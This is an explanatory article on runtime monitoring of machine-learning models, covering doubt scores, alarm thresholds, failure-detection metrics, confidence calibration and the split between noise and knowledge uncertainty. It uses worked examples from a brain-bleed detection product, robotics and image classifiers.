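# Monitoring a machine-learning model with a separate uncertainty module

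## What a monitor consists of and how it is scored

A machine-learning model is a program that learns a task from examples, such as brain scans labelled with a doctor's diagnosis. It returns an output for every case it receives, whether or not the output is good, and usually nobody has the correct answer to compare it with. Runtime monitoring runs a second component beside the model to estimate how far each output can be trusted, and triggers an alarm when that estimate is too low. Much of the work comes from fields where one wrong output can hurt someone, such as medical imaging, driving and aviation.

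### The parts of a monitor

Radiology departments use software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for one such product, which the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. The product outputs yes or no and marks suspicious slices. Its maker has not disclosed how it works or what data it was trained on. So the researchers trained five neural networks for the same task on 18,370 scans from a public competition, and ran all five on every scan the product read.

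The commercial product is the *primary model*, which does the task. The five networks form the *uncertainty module*, which only estimates how reliable the primary model's output is. This estimate is a number called the *doubt score*. A higher score means that failure (an output that is wrong by the standard of the task) is more likely. Here the doubt score is the percentage of the five networks whose outputs contradict the product's, so it ranges from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%.

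A *threshold* turns the score into an alarm. The alarm goes off if at least three of the five networks contradict a reported bleed, or if all five contradict a report of no bleed. Fang and colleagues chose these values with radiologists after examining the product's accuracy at each level of agreement. The last part is the *action* that follows an alarm. Here, the radiologist sets the product's answer aside and reads the scan by the usual procedure. In robotics the action is often more drastic. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) lists handing control to a less capable but safer system or to a human operator, and switching to a fail-safe mode. *Monitor* refers to the score, threshold and action together.

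Fang and colleagues tested their monitor on 2,919 scans. The product was right on 2,327 of them and wrong on 592. All five networks agreed with it on 1,479 of the correct readings, mostly obvious bleeds and clearly normal brains. At least one network disagreed with it on 454 of the 592 errors, and all five agreed with it on the other 138. Most of those 138 scans showed either an extremely faint bleed or something that looks like blood on a scan, such as calcification or a tumour. These errors are the worst cases for this kind of monitor, because the radiologist sees full agreement and has less reason to look again.

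### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The brain-scan module checks whether an output is wrong. Engineers also build monitors that check whether an input is unusual, which they can do without running the primary model, by comparing the input with the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two checks strictly separate. A model can process an unusual input correctly and fail on an ordinary one, so an alarm about an unusual input indicates risk, but the output may still be fine.

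Detecting whether the system is getting worse over time requires a stream of cases. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking the level of agreement daily, weekly or monthly. A marked change might point to different patients, new scanner settings or a new routine in the department, but it would not show which scans the product had misread.

Testers can score a monitor on how well it detects wrong outputs or unusual inputs. For wrong outputs, they need the correct output for every test case. For unusual inputs, they need to know which inputs came from outside the training conditions, whether or not the primary model made errors on them. A monitor can do well at one task and badly at the other. The measures below all score how well a monitor detects the primary model's failures.

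### Counting failures and alarms

In this example, a primary model handles 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. Its monitor has a *detection rate* of 80%, meaning that it raises an alarm on 80% of wrong outputs, and a *false-alarm rate* of 5%, meaning that it raises an alarm on 5% of correct ones. Each case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the output is correct and whether the monitor raises an alarm.

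| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct outputs | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 alarms, about a quarter, are right. The usual measures are all ratios of numbers in this table. The last column below applies them to the brain scans, counting any disagreement as an alarm. That rule is much more sensitive than the one Fang and colleagues recommend, but their published counts are enough to calculate the measures for it.

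| Measure | How to compute it | Worked example | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | failures caught ÷ all failures | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ all correct outputs | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Share of alarms that are right | failures caught ÷ all alarms | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Coverage | cases without an alarm ÷ all cases | 0.935 | 0.55 |
| Selective risk | failures missed ÷ cases without an alarm | 0.0043 | 0.085 |
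| Safety gain | failures caught ÷ all cases | 0.016 | 0.156 |
| Residual hazard | failures missed ÷ all cases | 0.004 | 0.047 |
| Availability cost | false alarms ÷ all cases | 0.049 | 0.291 |

*Coverage* and *selective risk* come from research on selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of cases the monitor lets through, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. In the worked example, coverage is 93.5% and selective risk is 0.43%, down from 2%.

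All these numbers depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots detection rate against false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen correct output, with ties counting as half. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5, and a score that ranks every failure above every correct output has an AUROC of 1.

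### Why a good score can produce mostly false alarms

The monitor in the worked example detects 80% of failures at a 5% false-alarm rate, which corresponds to a high AUROC of about 0.96 if the doubt scores of failures and of correct outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. But three out of four of its alarms are false, because the example has 49 correct outputs for every failure. AUROC doesn't reflect this imbalance because it compares one failure with one correct output at a time.

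The arithmetic is short. The odds that an alarm is right equal the odds of failure multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate:

(200 ÷ 9,800) × (0.80 ÷ 0.05) = 16/49

That is about one right alarm for every three false ones. The same monitor would give four right alarms for every false one on a model that fails 20% of the time, and about one for every 62 false ones on a model that fails once in a thousand cases. Raising the threshold makes a larger share of the alarms right, but the monitor then misses more failures. Under the bell-curve assumption, a threshold that makes half of the alarms right catches about 118 of the 200 failures instead of 160.

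In computer security this is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson formalised it for attack detection, showing that when real attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector produces more false alarms than analysts can handle. Two decades later, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still ranks it among the main causes of alert fatigue.

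The hospital data show the effect in a real product. Fang and colleagues resampled their scans so that 30%, 15% or 5% of them had bleeds, and assumed that a radiologist who reviews a scan always gets it right. When 30% of scans had bleeds, acting on the alarms improved the accuracy of the product's "no bleed" answers by a relative 3.4%, with a needless-review rate of 1.1%. When 5% had bleeds, those answers were already 98% accurate. The same rule then improved accuracy by 0.41%, and the needless-review rate rose to 1.4%.

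For "bleed" answers, the trend was the opposite. As bleeds became rarer, the gain rose from 4.7% to 38% and needless reviews fell from 0.89% to 0.14%. This happened because a positive answer is more often wrong when the disease is rare, so the monitor had more failures to find. The relevant base rate for a monitor is how often the primary model fails on that kind of output, which can rise as the disease becomes rarer.

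### Scoring the system around the model

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost because coverage and selective risk leave out the harm that a wrong rejection can do. In their general form the three measures do not count failures at all. They compare the primary model on its own, the primary model with its monitor, and an imaginary model that is always right. Each of these earns a safety score and a mission score for what happens after the output, and the measures are differences between the scores, averaged over all cases:

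- safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- residual hazard = safety of the perfect model − safety with the monitor
- availability cost = mission score without the monitor − mission score with it

If every failure is equally dangerous and each case is independent of the others, the differences reduce to the shares in the table. Dario and colleagues use this simple version in their experiment on detecting runways from the air. In both versions, safety gain plus residual hazard equals the hazard of the unmonitored model. In the simple version, that hazard is the model's error rate (0.016 + 0.004 = 0.02 in the worked example).

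The three shares are fractions of all cases, so they can make a useless monitor look useful. Guerin and colleagues report a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154 for one monitor of a photograph classifier. The classifier was wrong on 0.325 of the images, so the monitor caught 0.074 ÷ 0.325, or 23%, of the failures. It also rejected 0.154 ÷ 0.675, or 23%, of the correct outputs. An alarm that went off at random on 23% of the images would have done as well. Converting published figures back into detection and false-alarm rates shows whether a reported safety gain is better than chance.

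The general form is worth the extra work when outputs have lasting consequences. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians, with a monitor that stops the car whenever the camera image or the detections look implausible. Scored image by image, the monitor seemed excellent: safety gain 0.187, residual hazard 0.060, availability cost 0.065. They then ran 53 complete simulated drives. Without the monitor, about 15% of the drives involved an accident. The monitor prevented half of those accidents but reduced availability by 80%. Because a single alarm ended the drive, a false-alarm rate that was low per image greatly reduced availability over a sequence of up to 220 images.

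In another test by Guerin and colleagues, a drone had to find somewhere to land in an emergency. Rejecting a safe spot can be dangerous in this test, because the fallback is to cut the motors and parachute down wherever the drone is. The safety gain was 0.805 when they scored each candidate spot separately and 0.108 when they scored the spot finally chosen. On some images the gain was negative, meaning the monitor made the landing more dangerous.

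*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of the field, likewise recommends judging a monitor inside the system it serves, for instance by running the same simulated scenarios with and without it. Image-by-image results are much easier to get and need no simulator. They are reasonable for comparing two doubt scores on the same primary model, but they don't reliably show whether a monitor is worth installing.

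### Where the idea comes from

The option of refusing to answer goes back to machines for reading printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and in 1970 he published a general rule for when to reject. Set the penalty for an error at 1 and the penalty for a rejection at t. If the best available answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so rejection has the lower penalty whenever 1 − p is greater than t. Cases exactly at the threshold are wrong with probability t, so one can work out the error rate from how the rejection rate changes as t changes.

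*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The brain-scan monitor has a similar design, with different rules for "bleed" and "no bleed".

Chow's rule needs no second component because it measures doubt using the classifier's own probabilities. In 1994, Bishop proposed using novelty detection to validate neural networks, which shifted attention to whether the input was unusual. Modules that learn from a particular system's failures came later, in computer vision. Rahman and colleagues trace them to an "evaluator" that Jammalamadaka and colleagues trained to judge the output of a program that estimates human poses. *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) then turned the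 idea into a general method called ALERT.

ALERT is a simple model that predicts how accurate an existing vision system will be on a given image. It was trained on the system's recorded accuracy on a set of images, using 14 generic image features such as colour, texture and the pattern of lines. ALERT uses only the input image, so it can reject an image before the vision system runs. It predicted failures better than chance for systems that label every pixel of an image, work out the perspective of a room, or predict how memorable a picture is. Where a vision system had its own confidence signal, that signal often predicted failures better than ALERT, and the sum of the two did better than either.

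Zhang and colleagues plotted accuracy against what they called the declaration rate, which in their curves is the same as coverage. They also proposed a score that gives +1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. In the worked example, the primary model alone earns 9,800 − 100 = 9,700 points. Adding the monitor lowers the total to 9,310 − 20 = 9,290, because it withholds 490 correct answers and prevents only 160 errors. The monitor would raise the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about three times the points for a correct one.

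ALERT had similar limits. It helped when the penalty for an error was between 0.14 and 9 times the value of a correct answer in its most favourable application, but only between 0.41 and 0.67 times in its least favourable. If the penalty is below the range, it is better to answer everything, and if it is above, it is better to answer nothing.

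## Confidence: what the primary model's own output already says

The brain-scan product returns only yes or no, so Fang and colleagues had to build their doubt score from other networks. Most classifiers (models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes) return more information. A neural network first computes one number per class, called the *logit*, and then converts the logits into probabilities. A monitor can turn these numbers into a doubt score with almost no extra computation, so a separate uncertainty module is worth adding only if it works better than that score.

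### Four scores from one output

The usual conversion is the *softmax*. It gives class k the probability exp(z_k) ÷ Σ exp(z_j), where z_k is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a network chooses between cat, dog and fox, and its logits are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the network's answer is "cat".

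| Score | Formula | Value here | Doubtful when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | max p_k | 0.665 | low |
| Entropy | −Σ p_k ln p_k | 0.83 | high |
| Margin | highest p − second-highest p | 0.42 | low |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(z_k) | −2.41 | high |

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1.10 (ln 3) when three classes share it equally. With two classes, top probability, margin and entropy always rank cases by uncertainty in the same order. With three, they can disagree, because the margin compares only the two most probable classes, while entropy measures how widely probability is spread across all of them. For example, the output (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) is more uncertain than (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) by margin (0.01 against 0.22), but less uncertain by entropy (0.74 against 1.05) and slightly less by top probability.

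Energy also depends on how large the logits are. Adding 3 to each logit in the example leaves every probability unchanged but moves the energy from −2.41 to −5.41. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) proposed using energy to spot unusual inputs, because training lowers the energy of familiar ones. The paper's network was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It gave one of those photographs a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

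Across six collections of unusual images, a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted 51% of the unusual ones when applied to the highest probability, and 33% when applied to energy. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 with the highest probability to 0.919 with energy. These tests measured how well each score detects unusual inputs, so they don't show whether energy is better at finding wrong outputs.

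### Calibration and ranking

A confidence of 0.8 ought to mean that the answer is right 80% of the time. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every p, the share of correct outputs among those with confidence p is p. To measure how far a model is from this, they sort its outputs into bins by confidence and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin.

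Calibration does not help a monitor find errors. A model that is right 90% of the time and always outputs a confidence of 0.9 has a calibration error of 0. Its AUROC is 0.5, because errors and correct outputs all have the same confidence, and any threshold rejects either everything or nothing. A second model is also right 90% of the time, but it outputs 0.7 whenever it is right and 0.5 whenever it is wrong. Its calibration error is high (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.32), yet a threshold of 0.6 removes every error.

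If engineers set the threshold with Chow's rule, they need calibrated probabilities. If they choose it by trying different values on labelled cases, a good ranking is enough.

Guo and colleagues found that larger, more accurate networks tended to be overconfident. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, a 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.5%, against 4.9% for an older five-layer design. Their explanation is that a large network soon classifies nearly all its training images correctly, and can then reduce its training loss further only by pushing its confidence towards 1.

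### Temperature scaling

To fix this, they divided all the logits by one number, the *temperature* T, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The class with the largest logit stays the same, so accuracy does not change. They chose the T that best fit a held-out set of labelled cases. This cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, and an ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) network's from 6.3% to 2.0%.

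With two classes, the probability of the winner depends only on the gap d between the two logits:

highest probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d ÷ T))

For any fixed T this rises with d, so the case with the larger gap always has the higher confidence.

| | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, gap 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Case B, gap 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Raising T alters the confidence values a great deal but never their order, so AUROC stays the same. The threshold needs resetting, however, because a cut-off of 0.8 accepts both cases at T = 1, only A at T = 2, and neither at T = 4.

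Researchers often state as a general fact that temperature scaling leaves the ranking by highest probability unchanged, as Kalita and Singh (2026) do in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* This is wrong for three or more classes, because the temperature also changes how much the less probable classes count. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which three images have top probabilities of 0.450, 0.400 and 0.380 at T = 1. At T = 0.3 the second image moves to first place, with 0.771 against 0.594 and 0.575, and at T = 3 it drops to last.

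In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), a temperature of about 15 lowered the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.841 to 0.789. Adjusting the logits can also improve the ranking. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) compared more than 20 tunable scores computed from the logits of 84 ImageNet classifiers. Some of the classifiers were very poor at ranking their own errors before tuning, but afterward they did about as well as others of the same accuracy, so their logits already contained the information needed to rank the errors.

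### The baseline of 2016

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, made the highest softmax probability the standard baseline. They measured how well it separated correct from incorrect predictions on image and text tasks, and also tried an extra module for detecting abnormal inputs.

| Task | Error rate | AUROC for errors | Mean confidence when wrong |
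|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The last column shows that the probability is misleading if read literally, because the digit classifier's wrong answers had an average confidence of 86%. The AUROCs are still high because correct answers usually had even higher confidence. On random noise, the digit classifier's average confidence was 91%, but ranking by confidence still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90.

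### How hard the baseline is to beat

Over the next few years, researchers in separate fields proposed many replacements, and each field used its own tests. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared methods from four of these fields on the same tests. They used six image collections and tested twelve scores on convolutional networks (the older standard design for images) and nine on vision transformers (a newer design). Some test images resembled the training data. Others were corrupted, for example by blurring, or came from a sub-class missing from training, such as a new breed of ape. The rest belonged to entirely new classes, so the model could not classify them correctly.

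They measured selective risk averaged over all thresholds. They preferred this to AUROC because some methods alter the primary model and so change which errors it makes. AUROC does not account for improvements in accuracy, and it can even rise when a method adds errors that are easy to spot.

No method beat the softmax baseline across the whole range. The figures below are for the convolutional networks and are multiplied by 1,000; lower is better. Dropout averaging runs the network 50 times with random parts switched off. ConfidNet is an added module that learns to predict the probability the network gives to the correct class.

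| Score | Wildlife photos | Wildlife, shifted | Tissue slides | Tissue, shifted | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 62.3 | 69.5 | 10.1 | 143 | 5.62 |
| Highest probability, dropout averaging | 52.6 | 65.9 | 6.93 | 151 | 5.23 |
| Largest logit | 90.2 | 87.8 | 10.1 | 143 | 6.38 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 144 | 5.04 | 132 | 5.32 |

The original ConfidNet paper reported a higher AUROC than dropout averaging on CIFAR-10, and Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and ConfidNet scored slightly worse than dropout on a measure that included this improvement. On the wildlife photographs, ConfidNet's score was more than twice as bad as the plain baseline's.

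In Jaeger and colleagues' tests, methods designed for unusual inputs did best on new classes, especially classes far removed from the task, and did worse than the baseline elsewhere. One of these methods measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. For a CIFAR-100 transformer, it scored 219 against the baseline's 238 on images from new classes, where lower is better, but 158 against 70 on unseen sub-classes. The largest logit, which is closely related to energy, showed much the same pattern.

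The finding is a little weaker than the headline claim. "Softmax baseline" covers both the plain and the dropout version, and which one is better varies. On shifted tissue slides, for example, dropout averaging raised a transformer's score from 62.5 to 304. ConfidNet also beat both versions on the tissue slides in the table, although results there varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues used ten runs instead of the usual five.

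They also found that 32-bit arithmetic lowers the baseline's score. A very confident network produces many probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, and those predictions can then no longer be ranked against each other. For a transformer on CIFAR-10, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95. A new method's lead of a few points over a 32-bit baseline may therefore come entirely from rounding.

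### What newer tests change

Kalita and Singh tested another way to measure confidence, which is to alter the image slightly, for instance by rotating or blurring it, and check whether the answer changes. Over 201 evaluations, this did worse on clean images, on average, than the highest probability in every family of models. For one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. They proved that an alteration can change the answer only if the gap between the top two logits is at most √2 times the size of the change it causes in the logits. So the test largely measures the gap, which the original output already contains. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the change predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

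The competing method did better when something had corrupted the confidence itself. It beat the logit gap on noisy images, though this gain did not carry over to other kinds of shift. It also achieved an AUROC of 0.83 in separating clean images from ones altered by an attacker, compared with 0.37 for the highest probability.

Adding a second signal to the baseline seems more promising than replacing it. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, confirm that distances between internal representations do worse than the highest probability when used alone. Their method removes the part of the representation that mostly separates the classes, since the probabilities already reflect it, and measures distance in what remains. Combined with the highest probability, it matched or beat the baseline in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images, and the three losses were negligible. The gains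 were largest where the baseline was weak. On two versions of one transformer, they were only 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points.

The baseline can also fail outright. *SpatialUQ* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.913 to 0.923 for confidence on ImageNet classifiers, but 0.401 on 25,596 chest X-rays, in a test that fixed the share of failures at 25%. Temperature scaling left it at 0.400. The paper attributes this to the X-ray model's training, which included deliberately softened labels and extra weight on rare classes. Entropy scored 0.177, which is far below chance, although the paper describes it as close to chance. Reversing the score would give 0.823, nearly as good as the paper's best combination of signals, at 0.832. The output therefore held plenty of information about errors, but a monitor that treated high entropy as doubt would have raised its alarms mostly on the wrong cases. Detecting this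 problem requires a test on labelled cases from the actual task.

Image-and-text models are another exception. CLIP classifies a picture by matching it to written class names, without training on the task. *ViLU* (2025) found that trained modules detected CLIP's errors better than a softmax-type score did on 13 image datasets. Language models need different scores because they output a probability for each word or part of a word, not for the whole answer.

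### Overconfidence far from the training data

The main objection to all these scores is that a network can make a prediction with near-total confidence on an input unlike anything it was trained on. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for a common family of networks, those built from ReLUs. A ReLU passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

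When any input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the top logit and each of the others grows in proportion to α. With two classes and a gap of 0.3α, the confidence is 0.57 at α = 1, 0.95 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 30. In the limit it reaches 1. A temperature of 3 only shifts the same confidences to values of α three times as large.

The theorem applies only to networks that are piecewise linear up to the softmax, which excludes vision transformers. It also requires that no two classes have identical slopes in the region concerned, and it does not cover a negligible set of directions. Most importantly, inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

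Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, the networks still gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%. Training a network to be unsure about noise reduced that share to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, although scaling the input further could still make the network nearly certain.

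Results with real photographs are less extreme. The CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers. But a threshold that accepted 95% of the ordinary images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. Milder changes do less damage. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* found that under distribution shift, confidence scores got worse only as much as one would expect from the drop in accuracy.

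## Uncertainty from noise and uncertainty from missing knowledge

The scores in the previous section all come from a single set of probabilities, which cannot show why a network is unsure. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads X-rays and predicts whether a bone will need a cast. Suppose it outputs 50% for a scan. The scan may be ambiguous, so that half of all patients with such a scan need a cast. Or the scan may clearly show one of two conditions, one that always needs a cast and one that never does, and the model cannot distinguish between them.

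*Noise uncertainty*, or aleatoric uncertainty, remains however much data the model receives, because cases with the same input can have different outcomes. *Knowledge uncertainty*, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from too little data or a poor model, and more data or a better model would remove it. An ambiguous scan causes noise uncertainty and a poorly trained model causes knowledge uncertainty, but the model's output can be 50% in both cases.

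Both kinds of uncertainty lead to failures, so a monitor that only has to raise an alarm can use their sum. The difference matters when deciding how to respond to the alarm. If the scan is ambiguous, better training would not reduce the uncertainty, and the sensible response is caution with that patient, such as a follow-up appointment. If the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, a radiologist may find the scan easy to read, so it helps to hand the case over and add similar scans to the training data for the benefit of later patients.

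### Splitting the total

Entropy measures the total. With logarithms to base 2 its unit is the bit, and a 50% prediction between two outcomes has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. To split this total, engineers need several predictions for the same input, for example from several models trained on the same task. The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and it has two parts:

total uncertainty = average entropy of the members + disagreement

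Suppose three models output probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for "cast". Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 each have an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, and the prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit. The three entropies average 0.65 bits, which leaves 0.35 bits of disagreement. If all three models output 0.5, the total is again 1 bit, but the average entropy is also 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero.

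The average entropy of the members' predictions estimates the uncertainty from noise, and the disagreement between members estimates the uncertainty from missing knowledge. This assumes that the members' probabilities are roughly right and that the members disagree where knowledge is missing.

Other losses give other versions of the split. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) gives the general form, in which expected loss is the loss that would remain if the model predicted the true probabilities, plus a measure of how far its prediction is from them. With squared error, both parts become variances, which suits models that predict a number.

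### Four methods and what they cost

A network that predicts a number, such as a temperature, can output a *variance* σ² alongside its prediction μ. Engineers train it by minimising the loss ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² ÷ (2σ²), where y is the correct answer. A larger variance reduces the second term but increases the first, so the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error on inputs of that kind. If predictions typically miss by 2, the network learns to output a variance near 4.

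This approach estimates only the uncertainty that comes from noise, and nothing in training controls that estimate on unfamiliar inputs. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) notes that Valdenegro-Toro and Mori found models that output a constant variance on such inputs.

A *deep ensemble* is a set of several such networks, trained on the same data from different random starting weights and all run on every input. Their predictions tend to be similar where training data are plentiful and to differ where data are sparse. The average of the variances they output estimates noise uncertainty, and the variance of their predictions estimates knowledge uncertainty. If three networks predict 10, 12 and 14, with variances of 4, 5 and 3, the combined prediction is 12. The noise part is 4 and the knowledge part is (2² + 0² + 2²) ÷ 3 = 2.7, so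 the total variance is 6.7.

*Monte Carlo dropout*, the dropout averaging that Jaeger and colleagues tested, gets several predictions from one network by switching off different random parts on each run. Engineers normally use dropout only during training, but here they leave it on while the network makes predictions. In the procedure from *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which deals with pulse signals, they record a prediction and a variance on each run, then average the variances and take the variance of the predictions, exactly as for an ensemble.

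An *evidential network* outputs a distribution over possible probabilities in a single run. For classification this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number α_k for each class. The predicted probability of class k is α_k ÷ S, where S is the sum of all the α values. S works like a count of examples, because the distribution becomes more concentrated as it grows. *JANUS* (2026) gives a formula for the noise part:

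noise = Σ (α_k ÷ S) × [ψ(S + 1) − ψ(α_k + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function. When the α values are whole numbers, the bracket is 1/(α_k + 1) + … + 1/S. The knowledge part is the total entropy minus the noise part. In the table below, the predicted probability is always 0.5 and the results are in bits.

| α values | Total | Noise | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 5, 5 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
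| 50, 50 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Knowledge uncertainty falls as the count rises, as it should. But in the first row, the values (1, 1) treat every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, which amounts to complete ignorance, yet the formula attributes 72% of the uncertainty to noise. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) note in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that Wimmer and colleagues have questioned whether it makes sense to write the total as a sum of the two kinds.

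The run-time cost depends mainly on how many times a network has to run for each input.

| Method | Runs per input | Networks in memory | Kinds estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output | 1 | 1 | noise |
| Deep ensemble of M networks | M | M | both |
| Monte Carlo dropout with T runs | T | 1 | both |
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | both |

An ensemble can run its members in parallel on suitable hardware, which reduces the delay but not the total computation. Evidential networks and modules that estimate both kinds of uncertainty for a model with frozen weights are appealing because they need less computation. For language models, semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of the answers vary across repeated runs.

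### Why an ordinary loss does not teach knowledge uncertainty

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that the uncertainty estimate from evidential networks is unsound. If it were sound, these networks would be the obvious choice for a monitor, because the estimate takes little compute. Their argument is easiest to follow for a coin of unknown bias, where the bias is the probability of heads.

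1. Training can teach a network a quantity if the loss is lowest, on average, when the output is correct. Ordinary losses do this for probabilities. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a prediction of 0.7 has the lowest average squared error.
2. Knowledge uncertainty has no correct value in the data. The coin's bias is one fixed number. A distribution over possible biases describes how much someone has learned about the coin, and there are no samples of such a distribution to learn from.
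3. The proposed losses therefore compare a whole distribution with a single toss. They compute the ordinary loss for each possible bias and take the average.
4. The usual losses are convex, which means that this average is never lower than the loss for the average bias. Spreading the prediction over several biases can only add to the loss.

To illustrate the last step, suppose one network divides its weight equally between biases of 0.6 and 0.8, and another puts all its weight on 0.7. The concentrated prediction has a lower average squared error whichever way the coin lands. If it lands heads, the error is 0.3² = 0.09 for the concentrated prediction and (0.4² + 0.2²) ÷ 2 = 0.10 for the spread-out one. If it lands tails, the errors are 0.49 and 0.50.

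The loss is therefore lowest at complete certainty, whether after ten tosses or a million. In a Bayesian calculation, uncertainty instead shrinks as the number of tosses grows. The calculation can start from the Dirichlet values (1, 1) and add one to the matching value for each toss. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the values are (8, 4) and the standard deviation of the estimated bias is 0.13. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the standard deviation is 0.014.

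Many evidential methods penalize certainty with a weight λ. Bengs and colleagues prove that the result is still complete certainty if λ is too small, and that the distribution never settles on the true bias if λ is too large. They also simulate a fair coin and compute the distribution with the lowest loss. The table gives its average entropy, which ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 9.97 for complete ignorance.

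| λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

In the paper's own simulation, uncertainty decreases with sample size for every λ of 0.1 or more, although the paper's conclusion states that it does not. But the amount of uncertainty has no clear meaning. A network with λ = 0.1 and 1,000 tosses has the same entropy as one with λ = 10 and 100,000 tosses, so the choice of λ largely determines how uncertain the network appears.

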